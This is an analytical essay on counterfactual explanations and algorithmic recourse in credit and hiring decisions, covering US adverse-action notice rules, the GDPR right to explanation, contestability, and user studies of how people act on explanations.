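A rule against advice that changes only the prediction could also fail people who are already qualified. In the opening table, 100 of the 500 applicants with no degree and few commits are good engineers. Some of them may have written plenty of code that they can't publish because it belongs to a former employer. If one of them spends a weekend putting her own projects on GitHub, her skills don't change, but the model's prediction becomes more accurate. The rule would exclude this advice along with advice to fake commits, and she might end up getting a degree she doesn't need. She could instead contest the decision, which König and colleagues note may also get a person accepted,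 if the company is willing to look at other evidence of her skill.

They also accept that gaming may be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose. An applicant could reasonably think it justified when a company judges people by how often they update their GitHub profiles.

The other objection is that the company has to know what causes what. Karimi and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations relating the features, and ICR also requires knowing how the features relate to the real outcome. Lenders and employers have little data on that relationship, because they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

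Even the commits are less clear-cut than the example suggests, because their number can rise through improvement or gaming. Someone who writes code every day to get more commits will probably become a better programmer, while someone who runs a script to generate them won't. A company that wants its advice to keep working would have to recommend regular coding instead of a number of commits, and then find a way to tell real practice from scripted commits when people reapply.

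Advice limited to improvement also gives the company more influence over people's lives, since the company decides what counts as qualified. König and colleagues warn that institutions could use recourse to steer applicants towards the institutions' own goals, even when these conflict with what the applicants want. An employer that recommends a particular degree may get engineers who suit it well, while the applicants pay for training that other employers don't value.

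## Credit denial notices in the United States and the right to an explanation in Europe

The lenders in the examples so far could choose what to tell a rejected applicant, but real lenders have to follow laws about explanations. Legislators in the United States and the European Union wrote the main laws before researchers proposed counterfactual explanations for decisions about people.

### What a US lender has to disclose

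The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also required lenders to give specific reasons when they reject an application, close an account or refuse to raise a credit limit. The details are in Regulation B and its official interpretation, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains.

The notice must give the principal reasons, meaning the factors that counted most against the applicant. Telling her that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the key factors behind that score, but the lender must still give its own reasons for the denial.

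In the United States, a lender that denies credit "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. It must also name any factor that was a reason for the denial, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its relevance may not be clear to her.

For lenders that use a scoring system, the interpretation suggests two ways to find the reasons for a denial. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors on which she falls furthest below it. The first method uses the average for applicants who just passed, and the second uses the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

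### One applicant, two explanations

Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income, two for each year of credit history and two for each year in the current job. It approves applicants with at least 66 points. One applicant earns $50,000, has two years of credit history and has been in her job for three years, so she has 60 points.

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
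| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 50 | 46 | 62 |
| Credit history | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Time in job | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 67 | 82 |

The two official methods give different main reasons for the same decision. By the first, her main weakness is her credit history, which is 10 points below average. Her income can't appear in the notice because she earns more than the typical applicant who just passed. By the second, her main weakness is her income, at 12 points below average, followed by her credit history at 8.

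To find the nearest counterfactual, the lender looks for the smallest change worth 6 points. She could earn $6,000 more, or have three more years of credit history or three more in her job. Suppose the lender divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues do, and these deviations are $10,000 for income, four years for credit history and two years for time in the job. The scaled changes are 0.6, 0.75 and 1.5. The income change is the smallest, so the explanation is "had you earned $6,000 more, you would have got the loan". A lender that uses the first official method would send her a notice about her credit history, while its counterfactual explanation would mention only her income.

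The methods give different results because they measure different distances. Barocas and colleagues point out that neither official method uses the decision boundary. Both identify extreme deficiencies, whereas a counterfactual search finds the smallest change that would cross the boundary. With this lender's rule, the search recommends a higher income to every rejected applicant, because a typical difference in income is worth 10 points, compared with 8 for credit history and 4 for time in the job. Someone who earns $64,000 but has no credit history and has just started her job would learn only that she needed $2,000 more.

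Neither explanation includes the applicant's easiest option, which is to stay in her job and keep her credit accounts open. Both of her time-based factors would then increase together, and she would gain the 6 points in 18 months without a raise.

Barocas and colleagues see principal reasons as a justification for the lender's decision and counterfactual explanations as guidance for future decisions. An applicant who gets only the guidance may never learn what counted most against her. Some scholars have suggested that counterfactuals would serve the purpose of the US notices, and a Senate report on the 1976 amendments says that rejected applicants should learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". But the official interpretation doesn't let lenders leave out any principal reason. In the example, a notice with only the counterfactual would omit credit history, which both official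 methods rank first or second.

The same rule conflicts with the proposal, discussed earlier, that notices should list only features applicants can usefully change. A lender could give such a list as separate advice, but not in place of the principal reasons.

### The US rules in December 2026

Complex models make it harder for a lender to know its reasons for denying credit. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender can't lawfully use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote adds that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that lenders using AI should not tick reasons on a sample form if those reasons don't match the real ones.

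Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal, which covered 67 guidance documents, was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). In its notice of withdrawal, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB applied a general policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute the documents' content.

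The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute, so it still applies without the circulars. The official interpretation also still contains the two methods and the rule against leaving out a principal reason. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from July 21, 2026, but the amendments concern indirect discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A lender with a complex model must therefore still give accurate reasons, but it no longer has an official statement of what that means for such models. A court could still reach the circulars' conclusions from the regulation itself.

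### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions of all kinds, not just those about credit. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent. When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, and legal scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation.

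The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that question on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract for €10 a month. A mobile operator had refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the firm that made the assessment, told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

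An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the authority enforcing the ruling thought the firm had done enough. CK went back to court, and the second court appointed an expert. The expert wanted the firm to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted it to list the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

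The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that she must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how, and that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far a variation in those data would have led to a different result.

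That suggestion comes close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 could satisfy the GDPR. But the Court presents it as one suitable way to explain a decision and doesn't require it. The Court also doesn't specify which data the firm should vary or whether it should report the smallest change that would have helped. The expert's examples of CK's data were her date of birth, address and sex. Telling her that she would have passed had she been ten years older would fit the Court's wording, even though it wouldn't help her get a phone.

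A firm can't withhold an entire explanation by citing trade secrets. If it believes the explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A lender worried that too many counterfactuals would reveal its model would have to argue this before the authority or court.

### No duty to give advice that works

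Neither the US notice rules nor the Court's account of the GDPR requires the explanation to describe a change the applicant can make. US lenders must sometimes disclose reasons the applicant can't change. For example, if a lender automatically rejects people who have gone bankrupt or who are minors, the notice has to say so. The SHAP notices discussed earlier, many of which listed nothing that would have helped on its own, could still be lawful if they accurately gave the principal reasons.

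These rules don't require a lender to keep the same model either. US notices must describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored", and the Court of Justice refers to the procedure a firm "actually applied". Both concern a decision the firm has already made, so a lender can send an accurate explanation and replace its model the next day, unless it has promised to honour the explanation.

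A lender also doesn't have to say how one feature affects another. A US lender can give "income" as a reason on the notice without saying whether the applicant's income was too low or too high. A European lender can find out how different data would have changed the result by editing the applicant's file and running the model again, without knowing whether people who earn more also save or spend more.

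For the GDPR, this gap is smaller than it seems. The Court says that the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which requires a true account of what happened, not a forecast. The US notices have a wider purpose. The CFPB explained in its 2022 circular that Congress wanted to discourage discrimination, help people correct mistakes, and educate them so that they could improve their credit. A notice that says only "length of credit history" does little to help people improve their credit. But it makes no prediction, so it can't mislead an applicant the way "earn $6,000 more" can if she changes jobs to do it.

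### Using an explanation to contest a decision

If the law mainly serves people who want to challenge a decision, it matters how well counterfactual explanations help them do so. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Their standard is fairly low, since the information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Even so, they are pessimistic about counterfactual explanations in their usual form.

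Applicants and lenders have different interests, which is part of the trouble. An applicant who asks for recourse accepts the decision and trusts the lender's advice. If she contests the decision instead, she suspects a mistake, and the lender may prefer that she doesn't find one.

Discrimination is the most promising case. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a rejected job applicant who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The employer's software reports the extra year because it is the smaller change, but only the counterfactual about race gives Kenji grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to use it, however large the change is by the software's measure.

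Methods designed for recourse hold race fixed, so they would never show an applicant that he would have been approved if his race were different. One counterfactual therefore can't be expected to serve as both advice to the applicant and evidence of discrimination.

Testing for discrimination may also take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. An employer would have to run seven tests to check every combination of changes to three yes-or-no features, and 1,023 tests for ten features.

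Sometimes even the right counterfactual isn't enough to prove discrimination. Kyle Behm, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit, had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs at firms that used personality tests. He could show that the test had kept him from getting an interview only if he would have got one with a better score. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to show that his work was unaffected, but another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might have had none.

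Proxies for race raise a similar problem. Suppose a rejected borrower learns that a different postcode would have got her the loan. Until July 2026, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on protected groups. The 2026 amendments removed this test, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The borrower's counterfactual is still true, but it gives her a weaker case under the regulation. Two organisations sued over the amendments on October 29, 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), so the rule may change again.

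A person can also argue that a generally accurate model is wrong about him. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so linking them to fatigue is reasonable for most people. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Once he learns from the counterfactual that the model relied on his diet, he can use his diagnosis to argue that the link doesn't apply to him, but only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

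### Finding an error in the file

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactual explanations to help people spot errors in their data. Huang and Grote think they are a poor tool for this. In their example, a bank rejects Aisha's mortgage application because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain value would have been enough, she can calculate that hers is already lower. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that a higher income or a larger down payment would have been enough, and then she wouldn't notice the error.

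The same could happen to the applicant with 60 points. Suppose she really has seven years of credit history and a clerk typed two. Her correct total is 70, so she should have got the loan. The counterfactual explanation, that she would have got the loan if she earned $6,000 more, gives no hint of the error. The notice listing "length of credit history" at least identifies the right part of her file, though she may conclude that seven years weren't enough.

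Huang and Grote propose that the bank show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct. The GDPR already gives people a copy of their data, partly so that they can check it. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that a Colorado law taking effect on January 1, 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and to offer a way to correct mistakes. For errors like Aisha's, showing applicants their records is much more reliable than any method of choosing counterfactuals, because she doesn't depend on the bank to mention the right feature.

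### Letting people ask their own questions

For the other cases, Huang and Grote propose that people choose the counterfactuals themselves and test a limited number of them on the model. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better personality score and then with a different race. This makes it harder for a firm to select only the explanations that suit it. It also lets people draw on facts that the firm doesn't have, such as Behm's job reports.

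The number of questions has to be limited because the answers can reveal the model or other people's data. People then have to choose their questions carefully, and many won't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows his own life but not which parts of it are relevant. A doctor can ask the right questions, and Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge could do the same for people who want to contest a decision.

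This would remove much of the appeal of counterfactual explanations, which a firm can generate cheaply and without expert help. Huang and Grote accept this and leave open how much cost is reasonable. Their analysis also assumes that no human took part in the decision. If a loan officer made the final choice, the applicant would also need to know how the officer used the model's output, and no counterfactual about the model would include that information.

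The information the firm gave CK suggested that her credit was good, although the firm had assessed it as poor, and she couldn't check which was right. More questions wouldn't solve this problem, because a person who puts ten questions to a model through the firm's own website still has to trust that the answers come from the model used to reject her. Under the Court's procedure for trade secrets, an authority or a court can examine information that the applicant isn't allowed to see, which partly solves the problem.

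## A 65-year-old refused a loan: how much control the explanation implies

A counterfactual explanation can be true, and can even lead to approval, while giving an applicant the wrong idea of why the lender rejected him. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe a 65-year-old whose loan application fails. Two of the changes that would have reversed the decision are:

- being five to ten years younger
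- having $50,000 less debt and earning $20,000 more a year

The 65-year-old's age counted most against him, and by the model's measure, being younger would be a smaller change than having different debt and income. But he can't get younger, so an explanation restricted to actionable features mentions only his debt and income.

An invented scoring rule shows how much this leaves out. Suppose the bank gives one point for each $1,000 of income and subtracts 0.4 points for each $1,000 of debt and 8 points for each year of age past 60. It approves anyone with at least 46 points.

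| Applicant | Income | Debt | Points lost for age | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 65-year-old | $70,000 | $60,000 | 40 | 6 | Rejection |
| A 60-year-old with the same finances | $70,000 | $60,000 | 0 | 46 | Approval |
| The 65-year-old, with less debt and more income | $90,000 | $10,000 | 40 | 46 | Approval |

The recommended changes would add 40 points, exactly the number the bank deducts for his age. The bank is asking him to make up for being 65, but its explanation mentions only his finances. He could reasonably conclude that he borrowed too much and earned too little, and that the outcome had been under his control. If he knew that a 60-year-old with the same finances would have got the loan, he might complain, or look for a lender that doesn't count age.

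Barocas and colleagues warned that explanations chosen because their changes are easy to make could leave people "believing that their fate was determined by factors under their control". This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it, because the safeguard that excludes impossible advice also excludes the main reason for the decision.

### Recourse and long-term plans

The case for actionable advice is still serious. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) start from the fact that people reach distant goals through chains of smaller ones. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to take a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. A refusal threatens the whole plan, and the applicant can't make a new one without knowing what would lead to a different decision. They cite a study from New Jersey in which 42% of people with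 suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs. Of those, 45% couldn't find another, and 88% of those who did earned less.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano say that a person has recourse if she can reverse unfavourable decisions and knows that she can. They borrow from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that we value friends partly because they would still help us if our circumstances changed. Recourse is valuable in the same way, even to people who never use it, because they can plan without fearing that one refusal will ruin everything. They add a second argument for readers who care more about dignity than consequences. If dignity rests on the ability to choose goals and direct one's own life, people need to understand the rules that limit them.

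Their idea of recourse includes both advice and appeals against decisions based on wrong data. They draft a letter that describes a profile the model would accept, tells the applicant to appeal if she already fits it, and otherwise gives her a deadline for making the changes.

This letter wouldn't help the 65-year-old much. His file is correct, so he has no error to appeal against. He objects to the bank counting his age. For such cases, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recommend regular audits, in which stakeholders and experts compare the features a model uses with those that ought to matter. An audit might catch the deduction for age, but he wouldn't learn about it from the letter.

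They also see that advice can harm people. If a would-be pilot with poor eyesight could qualify only by having risky surgery, recommending the surgery suggests that she has only herself to blame if she doesn't have it. They therefore propose a limit on how burdensome a recommendation may be. Above that limit, the letter would still describe the easiest route, but with a warning that it is probably too burdensome to pursue. If many applicants reached the limit, that would be a sign that the system needed deeper reform.

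At the end of their paper, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano consider the objection that recourse puts another burden on people who have little time, money or energy to spare. Budde and colleagues share this worry, warning that advice that ignores people's circumstances can present structural constraints as personal shortcomings. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that society can reduce poverty and improve recourse at the same time. They add that rich and well-connected people already have recourse, since they can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket or call in a favour to get a job. On this view, refusing to give everyone else advice would leave that inequality in place.

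### Who is responsible for the refusal?

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that recourse helps people plan, but reject the view that actionable explanations are ethically better than other kinds. Their first objection is that such explanations shift responsibility from the institution to the applicant. They compare the bank to a landlord whose building has burned. The fire spread quickly because the builder had used flammable materials that broke safety regulations. The landlord could give tenants an actionable explanation by saying that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountains. This may be true, but it would be absurd as the explanation.

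The comparison is most convincing when the institution has done something wrong, as the landlord had. A bank that rejects someone who can't afford the repayments has not, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh agree that responsibility sometimes lies with the applicant. But they argue that an applicant who receives only advice can't tell whether the responsibility is his or the bank's. The fountains also sound absurd because they are mentioned instead of the real cause. A tenant who already knew about the flammable materials might welcome advice to insure her belongings. The example is therefore a better argument against giving only advice than against giving any advice.

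Sullivan and Kasirzadeh extend the objection to models that are fair by technical standards. COMPAS, a system used in US courts, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, and arrests depend partly on how the police patrol a neighbourhood. Telling a defendant that fewer past arrests would have lowered his score doesn't inform him about the policing, and neither does any other explanation that mentions only his own features, even ones he can't change. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would like explanations to cover such social causes where they matter, but concede that this would require a lot of background data that a model may not have.

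### What the advice takes for granted about his life

The second objection is that actionable explanations rest on hidden assumptions about people's lives. Several are familiar from earlier sections: the advice may overlook barriers such as discrimination in hiring, may treat a change as equally hard for everyone, and may ignore how long it takes. The last of these is worse for the 65-year-old than it looks. Under the invented rule, he loses another 8 points on every birthday. If he needs two years to pay off $50,000 and raise his income, he will be 67 when he reapplies:

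90 − 4 − 56 = 30

He will have done everything the bank recommended and still be 16 points short. He can't control his age, but it will keep rising, so an explanation that omits it also leaves him unaware that the advice will expire.

The advice can also imply a judgement about how people should live. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give the example of a recommendation to pay off debt by cutting non-essential spending. Someone has to decide what is non-essential, and donations to their church or family gatherings are essential to some people. For a 65-year-old, earning $20,000 more might mean putting off retirement.

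Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that recourse usually begins too late, after the goal is fixed, and so leaves out how the goal came to seem worth pursuing. Ji uses "the illusion of opting" for cases in which AI systems appear to offer people a meaningful choice about their future but weaken their ability to form and revise their own goals. It may be too much to expect a rejection letter to help an applicant rethink his plans, but he can better decide whether the loan is worth several more years of work if he knows that the bank is asking for them because of his age and that another lender might not.

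### Choosing among thousands of true explanations

The third objection, which gives the paper its title, is about how a bank picks one explanation from many. Suppose a model has ten features, each with five other possible values. There are 50 ways to change one feature, 1,125 ways to change two and 15,000 ways to change three, or 16,175 in all. If only 1% of these changes led to approval, the bank would have about 160 true explanations to choose from.

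Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. A bank could likewise search for an explanation that doesn't reveal bias, or give a regulator a different one from the applicant's. The comparison isn't exact, because p-hacking tends to produce false findings, while each of these explanations is true of the model. The selection is misleading, and it is hard to detect from a single explanation because an applicant who checks the claim about his debt and income will find that it is correct.

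They recommend that developers publish their assumptions and their method for choosing counterfactuals in advance, as scientists preregister studies, and keep to them even if users dislike the results. They also want to move away from tools that let people browse counterfactuals until they find one that suits them. This conflicts with Huang and Grote's proposal that people who contest a decision should choose the counterfactuals to test. Both want to stop firms from selecting self-serving explanations, but a ban on browsing would also stop the 65-year-old from asking what would have happened at 60. Fixing the method for the bank's own explanation and giving applicants a separate right to ask questions would meet both concerns.

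### Putting understanding first

As an alternative, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that explanations should aim first at understanding, which means grasping the main things a decision depended on. In their example, a ripe apple falls from a tree because its stem has weakened and the Earth's gravity pulls it down. The moon's gravity also has a tiny effect, but someone who knew only about the moon wouldn't understand why the apple fell. In the loan case, they consider the applicant's age central to the explanation and his debt peripheral.

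A counterfactual explanation meant to describe the model rather than guide the applicant may include an impossible change. For example, it can mention a lower age if lowering the age would change the model's output.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't offer a method for finding the core, and they admit that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for it. They suggest, among other things, looking for features that matter across many applicants. This could fail in the case they describe, because under the invented rule age makes no difference to anyone aged 60 or under. If most applicants are in that group, age will hardly appear among those features. The bank would have to look at what counted against this applicant in particular, and reasonable ways of doing that can give different answers, as the two official US methods did.

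Even a perfect account of the reasons may not help someone who needs the money, though Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that it does, because knowing which options are closed helps people plan. They compare it to learning the rules of a game instead of being told the next move. The 65-year-old could try another lender, and he would know not to wait. But if he is about to inherit $50,000 and has a better-paid job lined up, he needs the explanation about his debt and income, and he couldn't work out those figures from the fact that his age counted most.

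The bank can give him both, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh acknowledge when they reply to objections. They say that an explanation aimed at understanding should always accompany a decision, and that advice may be added to it. They would call the advice a recommendation, following Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*. This makes their disagreement with Venkatasubramanian and Alfano smaller than it first appears, since neither side objects to the other's kind of information. A letter that satisfied both might read:

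"Your age was the main reason for our decision. We would have lent to a 60-year-old with your income and debts. At 65, you would qualify if you owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more, but these changes would not be enough if you reapplied after your next birthday."

A bank has little reason to volunteer the first two sentences, because they invite a complaint. In the United States, it couldn't lawfully leave out a principal reason for the refusal but, as the previous section explained, it wouldn't have to say how his age had affected the decision.

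### The autonomy paradox

The advice in such a letter would be more useful if the bank knew whether he could follow it. Whether he can earn $20,000 more may depend on his health, whether he cares for his wife and when he hopes to retire. Barocas and colleagues argue that this puts the lender in a paradoxical position. It gives explanations out of respect for people's autonomy. If it doesn't know their circumstances, it has to decide for them which information will be useful, but if it finds out, it intrudes on their privacy, which is also part of their autonomy.

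Collecting more data would make the intrusion worse. A lender could try to learn about applicants' families and plans from social media, but it might then use what it found when deciding on loans. Barocas and colleagues expect that people would hide or change their friendships to get better credit. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that information should be shared only in ways that fit the setting it came from. For example, people tell their friends about an illness on different terms than they tell a bank.

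Barocas and colleagues don't reject all tailored advice. Some applicants would find a complete model overwhelming and would gladly give up some privacy for advice they could use. People do this when they hire a lawyer, and few would say they lose autonomy by it. But unlike a lawyer, a lender doesn't have to act in the applicant's interest.

The lender could ask for less information by using Budde and colleagues' approach, in which applicants state which features they can't change but don't have to explain why. The 65-year-old could rule out a higher income without mentioning his health, although the bank would still learn that his income is unlikely to grow. A representative with duties like a lawyer's could also help. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest representatives for people who can't easily act for themselves, such as some elderly or disabled applicants. The representative could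 learn about the applicant's life without telling the lender, but would need some way to test options on the lender's model.

### An experiment with internship applications

These arguments all assume something about how people respond to explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested how well people plan with them. They ran three experiments with online participants and analysed results from the 100, 100 and 102 people who passed the attention checks. The average age was between 33 and 37.

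Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had been rejected. Each student had a rating of zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a logistic regression determined who got an internship. Participants saw an explanation, presented as feedback from the hiring manager, and then chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. Each course added one star to a skill. The students were short of money and risked eviction, so they needed to reapply successfully as soon as possible. Participants earned a bonus of five cents for a successful plan that took two semesters and one cent for one that took three.

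The first experiment compared two explanations. The counterfactual showed the star ratings of one nearby profile that would have succeeded. The other, which the researchers call reason codes, listed the three most important skills in order, much like the principal reasons in a US credit notice. Reason codes are also closer to what Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want, because they describe what the decision depended on without prescribing a change.

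The researchers also varied the timetable, which neither the model nor the explanations reflected. Seven combinations of courses would lead to an internship. In the easy version, students could complete any of them in two semesters. In the hard version, the combination in the counterfactual took three semesters and only one of the others took two. The most important skill on the list was also unavailable in the first semester, so neither explanation led directly to the two-semester combination.

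The second experiment compared the list with a bar chart that also showed how much each skill mattered. The third compared it with two counterfactuals side by side. The table gives the share of plans that succeeded and the average number of semesters that successful plans took:

| Explanation | Plans that succeeded | Semesters, easy timetable | Semesters, hard timetable | Participants who preferred it |
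| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| Experiment 1: list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| Experiment 2: bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| Experiment 2: list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| Experiment 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| Experiment 3: list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

The researchers had expected the counterfactual to lead to more successful plans than the list, but the small difference in the first experiment wasn't statistically significant. With the hard timetable, the counterfactual led to much slower plans. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so the counterfactual's average of 2.90 means about nine in ten took three, compared with just under half for the list.

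Participants' comments suggest why. Most people who saw a counterfactual followed it closely. Those who saw the list often started with the top skill, but many moved on to the next if the top one would take too long. They also mentioned time more often. The bar chart gave more detail than the list but led to slightly slower plans on the hard timetable, apparently because the long bars made people more determined to improve the top skill.

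Two counterfactuals raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points. In a third version of the timetable, where students could complete one of the two recommended combinations in two semesters, two counterfactuals also led to faster plans than the list (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When both combinations took three semesters, nearly everyone who succeeded took three, although there was a faster plan that neither counterfactual showed. One participant wrote that "no matter what Harper would be risking coming close to being evicted".

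This participant thought she had less control over the decision than she did, whereas the 65-year-old might think he had more. A single counterfactual can lead to either mistake because it leaves out both the features that people can't change and the other changes that would have worked.

Researchers who judge explanations by what people prefer may overlook the ones that help most. In the first experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the counterfactual to the list, often because it was specific and made choosing courses easier. Some who preferred the list felt it left them more choice. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that people may dislike explanations that take more effort to use, even when these lead to better plans.

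The results show that counterfactuals can lead people to poor plans, but not how often this happens. The researchers designed the hard timetable so that the recommended plan would be slow. They argue that real applicants usually face circumstances an algorithm doesn't know about, which is plausible, but such circumstances won't always conflict with the advice. Participants had only a few cents at stake, and the students were imaginary. Participants also knew that more stars were always better, which gave the list an advantage over many US credit notices, which don't have to say which direction of change would help. Every student could succeed by taking courses, and none had been turned down because of something like age, so the experiment didn't test Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's main worry.

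### What other studies have measured

Some earlier results are more favorable to counterfactuals. According to Upadhyay and colleagues' review, Celar and Byrne found that counterfactual explanations made people's own decisions more accurate than causal explanations did. Wang and Yin, however, found that explanations based on features helped people understand a model that predicted reoffending better than counterfactuals did. The review also cites a survey of over 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, only 21% of which had been tested on users.

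Tešić and Hahn's study bears more directly on misplaced control. They found that counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend acting on features such as owning an office plant. But they told participants to assume that their friend had the time and money he needed, so the answers show what people thought would raise his salary rather than whether they thought he could make the changes. In the first experiment, the explanations made no significant difference for an advanced degree or a change of sector, which participants already expected to help. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in less familiar domains, which for most people probably include credit scoring.

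Other studies used loan refusals for different purposes. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) set out to measure how understandable and fair people found an explanation and how far they trusted the decision maker. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) looked at how consumers react to different explanations of a hypothetical refusal. Both built their counterfactuals only from actionable features, so neither design can show what happens when an explanation leaves out a decisive feature that the applicant can't change. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) asked participants to imagine being loan applicants and to rate how actionable an explanation was, using seven questions. Such ratings come close to measuring perceived control, but the internship experiments showed that people may prefer an explanation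 that leads them to a worse plan.

Experimental evidence suggests that counterfactuals can change people's beliefs about causes, and that people follow them even when a faster plan is available. The claim that they make a rejected applicant feel responsible for a decision that depended on his age rests on argument. The claim that lenders will search for explanations that hide bias also rests on argument, although lenders would have the opportunity because there are many true explanations to choose from. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite data when they warn about self-blame, but the data concern deaths from overdoses, suicide and alcoholism among middle-aged white Americans, not people who had received advice from a lender.

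*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) called for research on what people do after receiving an explanation and how it affects them. Researchers could start with a simple experiment on the 65-year-old's case, giving one group of participants only the explanation about debt and income and telling another group about the role of age as well. They could then ask both groups how far the decision depended on the applicant's own choices, and whether he should pay off his debt, try another lender or complain.
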